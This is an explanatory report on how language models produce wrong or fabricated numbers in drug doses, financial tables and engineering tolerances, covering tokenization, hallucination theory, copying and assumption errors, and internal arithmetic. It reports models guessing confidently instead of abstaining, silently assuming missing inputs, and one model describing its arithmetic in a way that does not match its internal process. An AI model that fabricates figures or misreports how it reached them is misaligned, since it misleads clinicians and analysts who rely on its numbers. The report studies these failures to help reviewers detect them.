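# Numerical fabrication by AI models in dosing, finance and engineering

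## What counts as a wrong number, and what it costs

Numerical fabrication occurs when an AI system produces a specific quantity that nothing supports, such as a dose that isn't in any formulary, a revenue figure that isn't in any filing, or a shaft diameter that can't be derived from any drawing. These systems are language models, which produce text piece by piece, choosing each piece from probabilities learned from a large body of text. Doctors, analysts and engineers use them to draft letters, summarise accounts and work through designs, all of which are full of numbers. Besides inventing a number, a model can copy the wrong cell of a table, multiply incorrectly, or repeat a figure that was right three years ago, and whoever gives the dose or cuts the metal needs protection from all of these errors.

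### How a language model writes a number

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few characters. In current models, a numeric token is typically a single digit and at most about three digits, according to Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*. To write 270, a model may pick 2, then 7, then 0, with each pick depending on the text before it. Some tokenizers split numbers less regularly. In an example from Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, 12345 is one token while 12346 is split into 123 and 46.

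The usual training method rewards a model for giving high probability to the exact token that came next in the training text. Zuo and colleagues point out that if the right digit was 3, the method penalises a 4 as heavily as a 7. Although the basic objective doesn't require it, the model still forms some information about the size of numbers, and Ni cites studies that partly recover this information from a model's internal states.

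A wrong number is hard to spot because the sentence containing it still reads normally. "The child weighs 81 kg" is as good English as "the child weighs 18 kg", and the reasoning before and after the swapped digits is often sound. A misspelt drug name is easier to notice because it looks odd.

### Wrong numbers and fabricated numbers

Tolerance is the largest deviation from the true value that a number's use can accept. In manufacturing, the word has a narrower meaning, the permitted variation of a dimension. From here on, a wrong number is any stated quantity outside the tolerance for its use, whatever the cause. A fabricated number is a specific quantity stated as fact that no source, given input or valid calculation supports.

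These definitions only partly overlap. If a nurse mistypes a weight and the model copies it, the result is wrong but not fabricated. A weight the model makes up is still fabricated if it happens to be correct. In a simulated resuscitation trial, *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* (2017), two of the infusions that nurses miscalculated also reached the right final dose by chance. Anyone who checks only final answers will pass a lucky guess without learning whether the next answer is likely to be right.

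### Four origins of a number

The origin of a number is how the model got it. In an invented case, which is not dosing advice, a model drafts a discharge letter for a child with a fever, including how much paracetamol syrup the parents should give.

- Copied: the child's weight, 18 kg, comes from the admission chart.
- Recalled: the dose, 15 mg per kilogram, comes from training. No document supplied to the model contains it.
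- Assumed: the chart does not mention which syrup the family has at home, so the model fills the gap with a common strength, 120 mg in 5 ml.
- Calculated: 18 × 15 gives 270 mg, and at 24 mg per millilitre that makes 11.25 ml.

If the bottle at home is the stronger kind, with 250 mg in 5 ml, the 11.25 ml contains 562.5 mg, a little over twice the intended dose. Someone had to ask which strength the bottle was to avoid this mistake, because the arithmetic is correct and rechecking it would give the same answer.

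Copied, recalled, calculated and assumed numbers look the same in the letter, but each has to be checked differently. A reader can check a copied number against the chart, a recalled one against a current reference, and a calculated one by redoing the calculation. For an assumed number, the reader has to ask someone who knows.

### How much error a use can bear

The Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024, on the World Bank's figures. Is "6%" a wrong number? Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that software check each displayed number against a reference value under a rule declared beforehand, and the answer depends on the rule. Under rounding to a whole number, 6% passes. Under rounding to one decimal, it fails. For approximate statements the proposal has a tolerance rule, which accepts a number when

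|stated − true| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |true|)

Here δ is a fixed amount and ρ is a proportion of the true value, and the larger tolerance applies. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 2%, a true value of 5.7 allows a deviation of 0.114. The text must also include a word such as "about", so the reader knows the figure is approximate.

Solatorio suggests approximate matching for journalism, one decimal place for economic growth, and exact equality for clinical doses. The rule for doses is stricter than some medical tests of human skill. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin*, which had medical students and doctors calculate doses of an anti-seizure drug, counted an error as significant only when it exceeded 10%. Exact equality makes sense for a dose already written in an order, because any difference in the displayed dose points to a fault. The looser rule makes sense when a doctor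 calculates a dose for an estimated body weight, since the result only has to be close enough to work without doing harm.

Consider three errors that look small on the page.

CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, uses a fictitious teaching case in which an 86-year-old takes 0.0625 mg of the heart drug digoxin a day, but a transfer list shows 0.625 mg, with one zero missing. The patient receives ten times the intended dose for four days and later dies.

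A company's table, headed "in thousands of dollars", shows revenue of 4,200, which means $4.2 million. A model that reads the heading as millions will copy the digits correctly but report $4.2 billion. If it misreads the whole table the same way, growth rates and profit margins still come out right because the factor of a thousand cancels, so a reader who checks only the ratios will miss the error. Merchant, Raban and Westbrook (2022), in *Caution*, describe a similar hospital error, in which a prescriber changed a dose of 1,050 mg to "1", meaning one gram, while the unit stayed at milligrams, so the order was for a thousandth of the intended dose.

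The last error is 0.02 mm on a 40 mm steel shaft that has to carry a bearing. For an inner ring that should stay put without excessive force, Simply Bearings' *ISO 286 Limits and Fits reference* suggests tolerance class k6, which lets the shaft measure between 2 and 18 micrometres over 40 mm. That range is 16 micrometres wide, so an error of 20 micrometres (0.02 mm) takes any acceptable shaft out of tolerance. The ring can creep around a shaft that is too thin as the machine runs, and a shaft that is too thick stretches the ring and uses up the clearance the balls need.

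That error is 0.05% of the diameter. An error of 0.05% in the child's 270 mg of paracetamol is about an eighth of a milligram, far less than any household syringe can measure. On revenue of $4.2 million it is $2,100, which is lost when a newspaper rounds the figure but is a problem for an accountant who has to make two ledgers agree to the cent. A 10% error would have passed in the phenytoin exercise, but a shaft 10% too thick will not fit into the bearing. A buyer or user can therefore learn very little from a percentage error without knowing what the number will be used for.

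### Why the rarer error can cost more

Error rates have a similar weakness because they count every error equally. Expected loss comes closer to measuring the harm to users. It is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm that kind causes, added up over all kinds. The figures in this comparison of two dosing systems are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Doses stated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
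| Wrong numbers | 400 (4%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Typical error | 15% too high or too low | ten times too high |
| Average cost of one error | $20 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost | $8,000 | $200,000 |

System B is right 99.9% of the time and would rank first on accuracy, but its errors cost 25 times as much as A's. To match A, it would have to cut its tenfold errors to one in 25,000 doses. Even if pharmacists caught half of B's errors at no cost, the rest would still cost $100,000. This result depends heavily on the figure of $20,000 per tenfold error, and anyone who thinks the average is below $800 should prefer B. An average that low might be right for paracetamol in a healthy adult who notices the absurd number of tablets, but it is wrong for digoxin.

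The harm from real errors is at least this uneven. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, had pharmacists review 35,260 medication orders at an Australian children's hospital and rate the potential harm of each of the 5,384 clinical prescribing errors they found. About 27% could have done little or no harm. Twenty-five errors, roughly one in 215, could have killed the patient. The average harm per error therefore depends mostly on those few errors, and a short test of a model may include none like them.

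### How often people get numbers wrong

A model's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with. Children's hospitals are a good source of one, because staff there calculate many doses from body weight, much as a model would have to. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2026) also reports that children are up to three times as likely as adults to experience a medication error.

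Westbrook and colleagues found 6.7 wrong doses per 100 orders when doctors wrote on paper charts. The rate rose to 7.7 in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing and was 6.0 a year after the change. Overdoses outnumbered underdoses throughout. For more than 80% of all prescribing errors, the records held no sign that staff had noticed. Far fewer errors, about 1.5 per 1,000 orders, demonstrably harmed a patient, though the researchers think this is probably an underestimate because they had only the records to go on. Of the 21 patients harmed, 15 had a dose error.

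Most of those wrong doses were presumably off by much less than a factor of ten. The usual reference for tenfold errors is *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012), which reviewed five years of incident reports at another children's hospital and found just over 250, or 0.062 per 100 patient-days. At two orders per patient-day, about the rate in the Australian hospital, that is one reported tenfold error in roughly 3,200 orders, though the conversion is imprecise because it combines data from two hospitals. Someone, most often a pharmacist or a nurse, caught nearly half of the errors before they reached the patient. More than a third arose only when staff gave the drug, too late for a pharmacist's review or an electronic ordering system to stop them. In a commentary on the study, Patient Safety Solutions notes that 22 reports described harm and that almost 30% of the errors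 would have given the patient far too little of the drug.

Voluntary reports miss many errors, however. HealthDay's *Drug Errors Common in Kids* (2002) covered Canadian research in which staff reported large dose errors at the time for one patient in 13,000, while a search of the charts found them for one in 766, about 17 times as often. If reporting at Doherty and Donnell's hospital was anywhere near as incomplete, the true rate of tenfold errors there was well above one in 3,200.

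Written tests avoid the reporting problem, and people do worse on them than one might hope. In *Errors in Drug Computations During Newborn Intensive Care* (1979), 95 nurses calculated doses for newborns, and one dose in every 12 was ten times too high or too low. Eleven paediatricians did better, making an error of some kind in one computation out of 26. Experience did not lower the nurses' error rate, and when judging whether an ordered dose was appropriate, the experienced nurses tended to be more certain of their wrong judgements. In *Medication knowledge, certainty, and risk of errors in health care* (2011), health-care staff correctly answered 80% of questions on dose calculation and 76% of those on converting units. Under the stress of the simulated resuscitation, nurses got 14 of 20 infusions wrong with conventional methods and none wrong with a calculating app.

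So the human baseline ranges from a fraction of a percent to 70%, depending on who counts what. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) collected published prescribing error rates of 0.6 to 53 per 1,000 orders, and the rate in the Australian audit was higher still for wrong doses alone. Much of the spread must come from differences in definitions and in how hard the researchers looked. A fair comparison with a model has to use the same unit (orders, computations or patients), the same threshold for an error, and the same point in the process, before or after a pharmacist has seen the number. It also has to separate errors by size. A model that got six doses wrong in every hundred would match the Australian doctors if most of those errors were small. If all six were tenfold errors, its rate of tenfold errors would be nearly 200 times the rate implied by the Canadian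 incident reports.

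## Finding the cause when a value was recalled, copied or assumed

A hospital can use an error rate to estimate how many wrong doses to expect, but a pharmacist who finds a wrong dose needs to know where it came from. Correcting the chart won't help if the model recalled the dose from training, nor will a better reference book if the model made up the patient's weight.

### Recalled values

The usual dose of paracetamol appears on many pages, but the reduced dose of an uncommon drug in kidney failure may appear in only one monograph, and many figures appear in no training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference in frequency sets a minimum on a model's errors even if every training document is correct.

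Their proof starts from the task of sorting statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods, by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its rate of missorting. A model sorts spellings well because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 possible wrong ones.

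For facts without a pattern, the result below holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- N is the number of training examples.
- s, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has.
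- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its likelier answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. Basic training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with such a gap could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

The formula means that a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. That share matters because it indicates how many facts the sample missed, an idea that Kalai and colleagues take from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear once, about a fifth of the next ones drawn will be new, and the model can only guess them. With s at 20%, the floor on the error rate is about 19%, less δ, for a billion examples and under 8% for a million.

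The formula is less informative about doses. If a drug has only seven plausible wrong doses, 2/m is 0.29, and a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor below zero, which rules nothing out. Related drugs also tend to have related doses, so a model can learn some of the pattern. The theory applies better to a small company's revenue, which could be any of thousands of values. The formula also ignores the size of an error, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

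Experiments broadly support this relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the error rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate can be below the share of one-off facts because, in the formula, miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their errors. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tested large models on China's licensing examination for pharmacists and reports that several made up drug names and doses when questions were obscure or detailed.

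Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. A model that is 30% sure of a dose scores 0.3 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

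*Paper close reading*, a blog commentary, raises several doubts about how much of the problem rare facts and grading explain. An older DeepSeek model had given three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, but when the blogger asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both said they didn't know. The commentary also asks why, if pursuing benchmark scores sustains guessing, leading models have come to hallucinate less while their scores kept rising. It adds that graders may reward a plausible falsehood because they can't recognise it.

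The falling error rates don't contradict the theorem, which covers models straight after basic training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers with a calculator attached, replying "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated. Some developers have also changed their scoring. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, mention that Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. But the habit of guessing persisted in late 2025, when Kalai and colleagues told four leading models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, the same incentive as deducting three or nine points for a wrong one. On that penalty scale all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This is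 good evidence that the models were overconfident, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused it. The doubt about graders seems to me a sound addition to the theory, since a grader who can't spot a false dose will reward it under any scoring rule.

Missing knowledge can't explain every wrong recall either. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions had given substantial probability to the correct answer in 16 to 47% of their wrong answers, and that this share rose with model size.

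An answer can be wrong even when the model gave its tokens a high probability. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, all now well out of date, on 249 questions about drug doses. Without a document to consult, GPT-4o got 58% right, although the tokens in its answers had an average probability of 0.82. Llama 3 got 32% right, with an average of 0.79.

Some recalled values were once correct. Copies of an old interest rate or dose limit have accumulated for years, while its replacement may appear in only a few recent pages. A model can state the old value even when it has learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests this with changes of office-holders, such as chief executives. It keeps only cases where a model has demonstrably learned the new fact, then counts how often the model states the old one. A reviewer can recognise an outdated number by finding it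 in an earlier edition of the reference, whereas an invented number usually matches no edition.

### Copied values

Suppose the company with revenue of $4.2 million publishes this invented table.

| In thousands of dollars | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| Operating profit | 610 | 655 |
| Net profit | 455 | 480 |

An analyst asks a model for the 2025 operating profit from a table, and the correct answer is $610,000. A model that reads the row below gives $455,000, one that reads the 2024 column gives $655,000, and one that misses the heading saying the figures are in thousands gives $610. If the model swaps the two years throughout, it reports a 7% fall in operating profit as a 7% rise.

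All of these wrong answers use digits that are in the table, so a program that only searches the source for matching digits will pass them. The reviewer also has to check the row, period and unit. An answer of $640,000 points to a different fault, because 640 isn't in the table and isn't a rounded version of any figure there. Solatorio notes that models sometimes cite the right dataset and still give the wrong figure.

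Such figures can come from the model's memory. To see how models handle a conflict between memory and a document, Wu and colleagues assembled more than 1,200 questions on six subjects. For the dose questions, they had GPT-4o write questions with answers in milligrams, based on UpToDate, a reference that clinicians use. Each model answered first from memory and then with the relevant document. The researchers also altered the documents, multiplying the correct dose by ten factors between 0.1 and 10.

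One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It corrected this to 30 mg when given the unaltered document. When an altered document gave an extreme value (3, 12 or 300 mg), the model rejected it but returned to its own wrong answer of 20 mg. When the altered document gave 45 mg, the model accepted it, which is a 50% overdose.

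Across all subjects, when a document was right and the model's remembered answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer in about 4 to 7% of cases. When the document was wrong and the remembered answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models were less likely to follow a document if its answer was far from their own, or if they had given their own answer a high probability. On dose questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86% to 82% and Claude Opus's from 83% to 72% when the researchers added four similar documents to the correct one.

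These percentages describe models from 2024 facing an unnaturally large number of false documents, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems make either mistake. Later work still finds the conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the accompanying text contained a plausible contradiction. The paper also suggests that earlier studies disagreed because the quality of their false evidence differed. In one, models stuck to memory 47% of the time after researchers had only swapped a name in the text. In another, they followed a fluent, coherent false passage 96% of the time. If that is right, a model is less likely to notice one wrong dose when the document is well written.

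*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change over time was the most consistent sign that a model would not use a supplied text that contradicted its memory. This is a problem for changeable figures because they are often the reason someone supplied the text. There is also no simple internal switch that makes a model use the document. Researchers had identified components that seemed to favour either memory or the supplied text, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later experiments in which these components swapped roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly.

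### Assumed values

A calculation needs all its inputs, but a model can produce an answer without them. In these invented cases, the user left one out.

| Request | Model's assumption | Stated result | True input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol for a six-year-old at 15 mg/kg | Weight 20 kg | 300 mg | 16 kg | 240 mg |
| Interest on a late $50,000 invoice at 6% a year | Due 30 days ago | $247 | Due 90 days ago | $740 |
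| Largest bending moment in an evenly loaded 4 m beam, supported at its ends | Load 2 kN per metre | 4 kN·m | 5 kN per metre | 10 kN·m |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. A reviewer can find the fault by working backwards. Dividing 300 mg by 15 mg per kilogram gives 20 kg, a weight that nobody supplied.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes requests with missing information from ambiguous ones. A careful reader can notice both readings of an ambiguous request, but a request that omits a weight reads clearly, and the user may not know that the weight matters. In a long conversation, an assumption from an early turn also affects every later answer, and may become visible only in the final result, if at all.

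Models often fail to ask for missing information. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with a premise or the goal removed. The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time, and about 50% of the time when explicitly told to ask. They asked less often on harder problems, where a reviewer would also find it harder to spot the gap.

Research agents, which search for material and write reports, have a similar weakness. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted their responses to incomplete requests into three groups: answering with no sign of noticing the gap, answering with a stated assumption, and asking the user. The first was the most common for every agent. When agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed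 no sign of noticing. This may be because agents mainly notice serious gaps. Stating an assumption doesn't improve the answer itself, but it lets the reader correct it.

On a simpler task, models asked good questions. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models from three developers followed instructions for stacking coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. Only four of the models' 168 questions were about position or direction, and nearly all asked for the missing detail, such as how many blue blocks to stack. The number of questions doesn't measure how many gaps the models missed. A stack of blocks also has only a few properties to specify, whereas a safe dose can depend on weight, age, kidney function, other drugs and the strength of the bottle.

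Sometimes the user supplies something false, such as the name of a drug that doesn't exist. Any dose the model gives for that drug is a fabrication. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can tell made-up medicines from real ones.

### Tracing a suspect number

A reviewer who doesn't know where a number came from can run four tests. Each test needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model may copy its previous answer. Each also needs a copy of the records, so that no dose altered for a test reaches a patient.

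**A reviewer can change an input and check whether the answer changes.** In the invented discharge letter, raising the child's weight from 18 to 22 kg should raise the dose from 270 to 330 mg. If the dose stays at 270, the model didn't use the weight on the chart. The reviewer can test the recalled 15 mg per kilogram by adding a reference page that gives 12, which should lower the 18 kg child's dose to 216 mg. If it doesn't, the model is probably relying on memory. The change should be modest because, as the olanzapine case showed, a model may reject an absurd value and still copy a plausible one. A tenfold change can therefore make the model look more independent of its documents than it is.

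**Removing an input.** When the reviewer deletes the weight, the model should ask for it. If it gives 300 mg instead, it has probably assumed 20 kg. If the reviewer deletes the operating-profit row and the model still answers $610,000, the figure came from memory or from another passage. Removal can't expose the assumed strength of the syrup, because the chart never contained it. To find that assumption, the reviewer has to list what the calculation needs and add whatever is missing. Given a strength of 250 mg in 5 ml, the model should lower the volume from 11.25 to 5.4 ml, which would show that the original answer relied on an assumed strength.

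A reviewer can ask the model for the source of a value. A useful reply names a document, page, row, period and unit that the reviewer can open and compare. But a model can also recall a reference from memory and get it wrong, as it can with a dose. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked the web pages that finance agents tried to open. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of the attempts went to sites that hadn't come up in its earlier searches, and across the models such addresses failed significantly more often than ones found by searching. Some of the addresses didn't exist, while other pages blocked automated access. A link that fails to open therefore doesn't prove that the number is false, and a working link supports the number only if the page contains it.

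If **repeating the question** gives answers that differ by more than the tolerance, at least one is wrong, and the model may be guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on this kind of variation. It targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, not errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from faulty data.

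Agreement between repeated answers proves much less than disagreement. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This reduced errors, but some wrong answers agreed and were kept, and some correct answers were lost. If a model gives the same wrong dose 80% of the time, it will give that dose in all five of five attempts about a third of the time. If it always assumes a weight of 20 kg, it will answer 300 mg however often the reviewer asks.

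## Finding the cause when a value was calculated

A reviewer can test a calculated value by repeating the model's calculation on a calculator with the same inputs. A different result means the model made an arithmetic error. If the result is the same but the value is still wrong, the error is in the formula or in an input, such as the assumed syrup strength in the discharge letter.

The size and pattern of an arithmetic error can also suggest its cause. Interpreting them takes some knowledge of how a model calculates without a tool call. A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as a calculator or code interpreter, for a result that the model then uses.

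### Adding from left to right

A person adding on paper starts with the units and carries to the left. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, before any of the columns that might carry into it. For example, 555,555 + 444,444 is 999,999, but increasing the last digit of the second number by one makes the sum 1,000,000, which changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1.

Tokens make it harder to line up digits by place value. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, with any remainder at the end. It splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 891234 into 891 and 234. Both numbers then start with a three-digit token, but 123 stands for 1.23 million and 891 for 891 thousand. Google's Gemini 2.5 models appear to use one token per digit, which avoids this mismatch but takes more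 tokens for long numbers.

The grouping also changes how much a model has to calculate at once. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that a model with three-digit tokens must produce all of 578 in one step, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can write the 5 and leave the rest for later steps.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers study how a model does arithmetic internally by recording its activity during a sum, altering part of that activity and seeing how the answer changes. They have worked mostly with small models and short sums, and have proposed several explanations. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 can illustrate most of them.

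In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers resembles turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which gives a last digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which corresponds to 95. When they deleted the helix from one model's activity, its addition got worse by about as much as when they deleted everything the model held about the number. The helix explained less about multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, so the models probably use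 something else as well.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a language model's addition as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. It says individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the inputs or the result. For 36 + 59, some might promote results in the nineties, others odd results, and others multiples of 5. Only 95 fits all three patterns. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, later found that three Llama 3 models use a shared core of such neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. A reviewer who suspects an arithmetic error in a word problem can therefore get useful evidence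 by giving the model the bare sum.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it had to end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest would have been 85, which is also the answer a person gets by forgetting to carry.

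When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw inside the model. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in such an explanation, but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model got the number. The tracing is also limited, since it works on a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

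Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one demonstration, a model was adding 347 and 231, which makes 578. They replaced the activity of its units group with activity from a sum ending in 3, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended change 51% of the time for units and 68.5% for hundreds. When the new units digit should have caused a carry, the tens digit mostly did not change, so the model seems to handle carries elsewhere.

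In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model, Qwen3-4B, handles carries, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Adding this carry to 5 gives 6, the first digit of the total, 651.

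The estimate is noisy, and the noise does most damage when the potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues give the chance of a carry error as

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. They estimate σ at about 0.05. At a potential of 1.51, an error is practically impossible. In 123 + 342 + 133 = 598, the potential for the hundreds is 0.98, and the formula gives a 34% chance that the model carries a 1 it shouldn't and starts its answer with a 6. The 0.05 comes from ten-digit sums, however, and Wen and colleagues tie it to the difficulty of the task, so a real model should do better on a sum this short.

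Their experiments also suggest that the carry is the weak point. They read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal activity and used them to correct its digits, after which about 87% of digits were right. This rose to 90.5% when they used the true column sum instead of the one they had read, and to 96% when they used the true carry.

The accounts disagree about whether there is a general method. The helix is one procedure that covers every sum in its range, while the bag of heuristics is a collection of narrow rules. Baeumel and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the rules are parts of the digit groups. In a small sample, they found an odd-or-even rule in the units group and a rule for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Wen and colleagues found that 9 and 0 are far apart in Qwen3-4B, whereas they would be neighbours on a clock face of ten digits. This would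 explain why most errors change a digit by one but few turn a 9 into a 0.

These studies may disagree partly because they used different models and sums, since two-digit numbers that fit in one token need little of the machinery that ten-digit numbers do. None of the studies found a model using the school procedure with its exact carries. They did not examine the internals of a leading model of late 2026, but errors in the answers of much larger models are consistent with that finding.

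### What the errors look like

Bie and colleagues asked seven systems from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length and give only the answer. They set 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and by 20 digits most models were making a noticeable number of errors. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python script and stayed close to perfect.

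The errors followed two main patterns. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together, these patterns account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fitted only the carry pattern, 8,081 fitted only misalignment, and 543 fitted both.

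The sum 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011 shows how different the results look. The three-digit shift and the misread heading are this report's additions for comparison.

| Stated total | Deviation | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 678,011 | 0.15% too low | Missed carry from the hundreds, which add up to 10 |
| 689,011 | 1.5% too high | Needless carry from the thousands, which add up to 9 |
| 5,679,006 | More than 8 times too high | One number shifted by one digit |
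| 555,678,456 | About 818 times too high | One number shifted by three digits |
| 679,011,000 | 1,000 times too high | Addition correct, unit or table heading misread |

A reader who knows roughly what to expect will notice a misalignment, but probably not a missed carry. The last two rows are easy to confuse, but a misread heading leaves the digits 679011 intact, while a misalignment shifts only one of the numbers and changes those digits.

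These errors reflect how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short token over. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to group digits in threes, most often misaligned digits by three places, while the Gemini models most often misaligned them by one. Models that use single-digit tokens misaligned digits more often overall, so single-digit tokens don't solve the problem.

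Bie and colleagues propose a model in which each close carry goes wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 10, the probability is 0.99^10, or about 90%. They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many carries each system got right before its first error. The counts were often near the prediction, especially for the open model Gemma 3 27B, although several systems did better than predicted on the last carry.

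About one column in five produces a close carry, so adding two 50-digit numbers produces about ten, but hardly anyone needs to add numbers that long. Long lists of ordinary numbers are a more realistic worry. If a model adds 50 six-digit invoice amounts one at a time, with p still at 1%, it does 49 additions with about 1.2 close carries each, or about 59 in all. The chance of a correct total then drops to about 55%. This estimate extrapolates from sums of two numbers, and the true p varies between models.

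Wen and colleagues' formula implies that p also varies within a sum. A column that adds up to 9 has a carry potential between 0.9 and 1. With σ at 0.05, the chance of an error is under 4% at 0.91 and 42% at 0.99, so a run of these columns should be far more likely to produce an error than a single one. The two groups used different models and methods but found the weakness in the same columns.

Ni notes that when a subtraction should give a negative answer, models often give the right digits without the minus sign, so 3,900 − 4,200 becomes 300 and a loss appears as a profit. Models have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9, perhaps because the tokens after the decimal point are 11 and 9. A model that makes this mistake can't be relied on to check whether a dose is under its limit.

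### What longer reasoning changes

Bie and colleagues asked the models for only the answer and don't state how much hidden reasoning each could use. Reasoning before answering should help with addition, because a model that writes out its steps can record a carry and read it back. Ni measured the effect of reasoning by running Google's Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on basic number tasks, such as adding, comparing and converting between formats.

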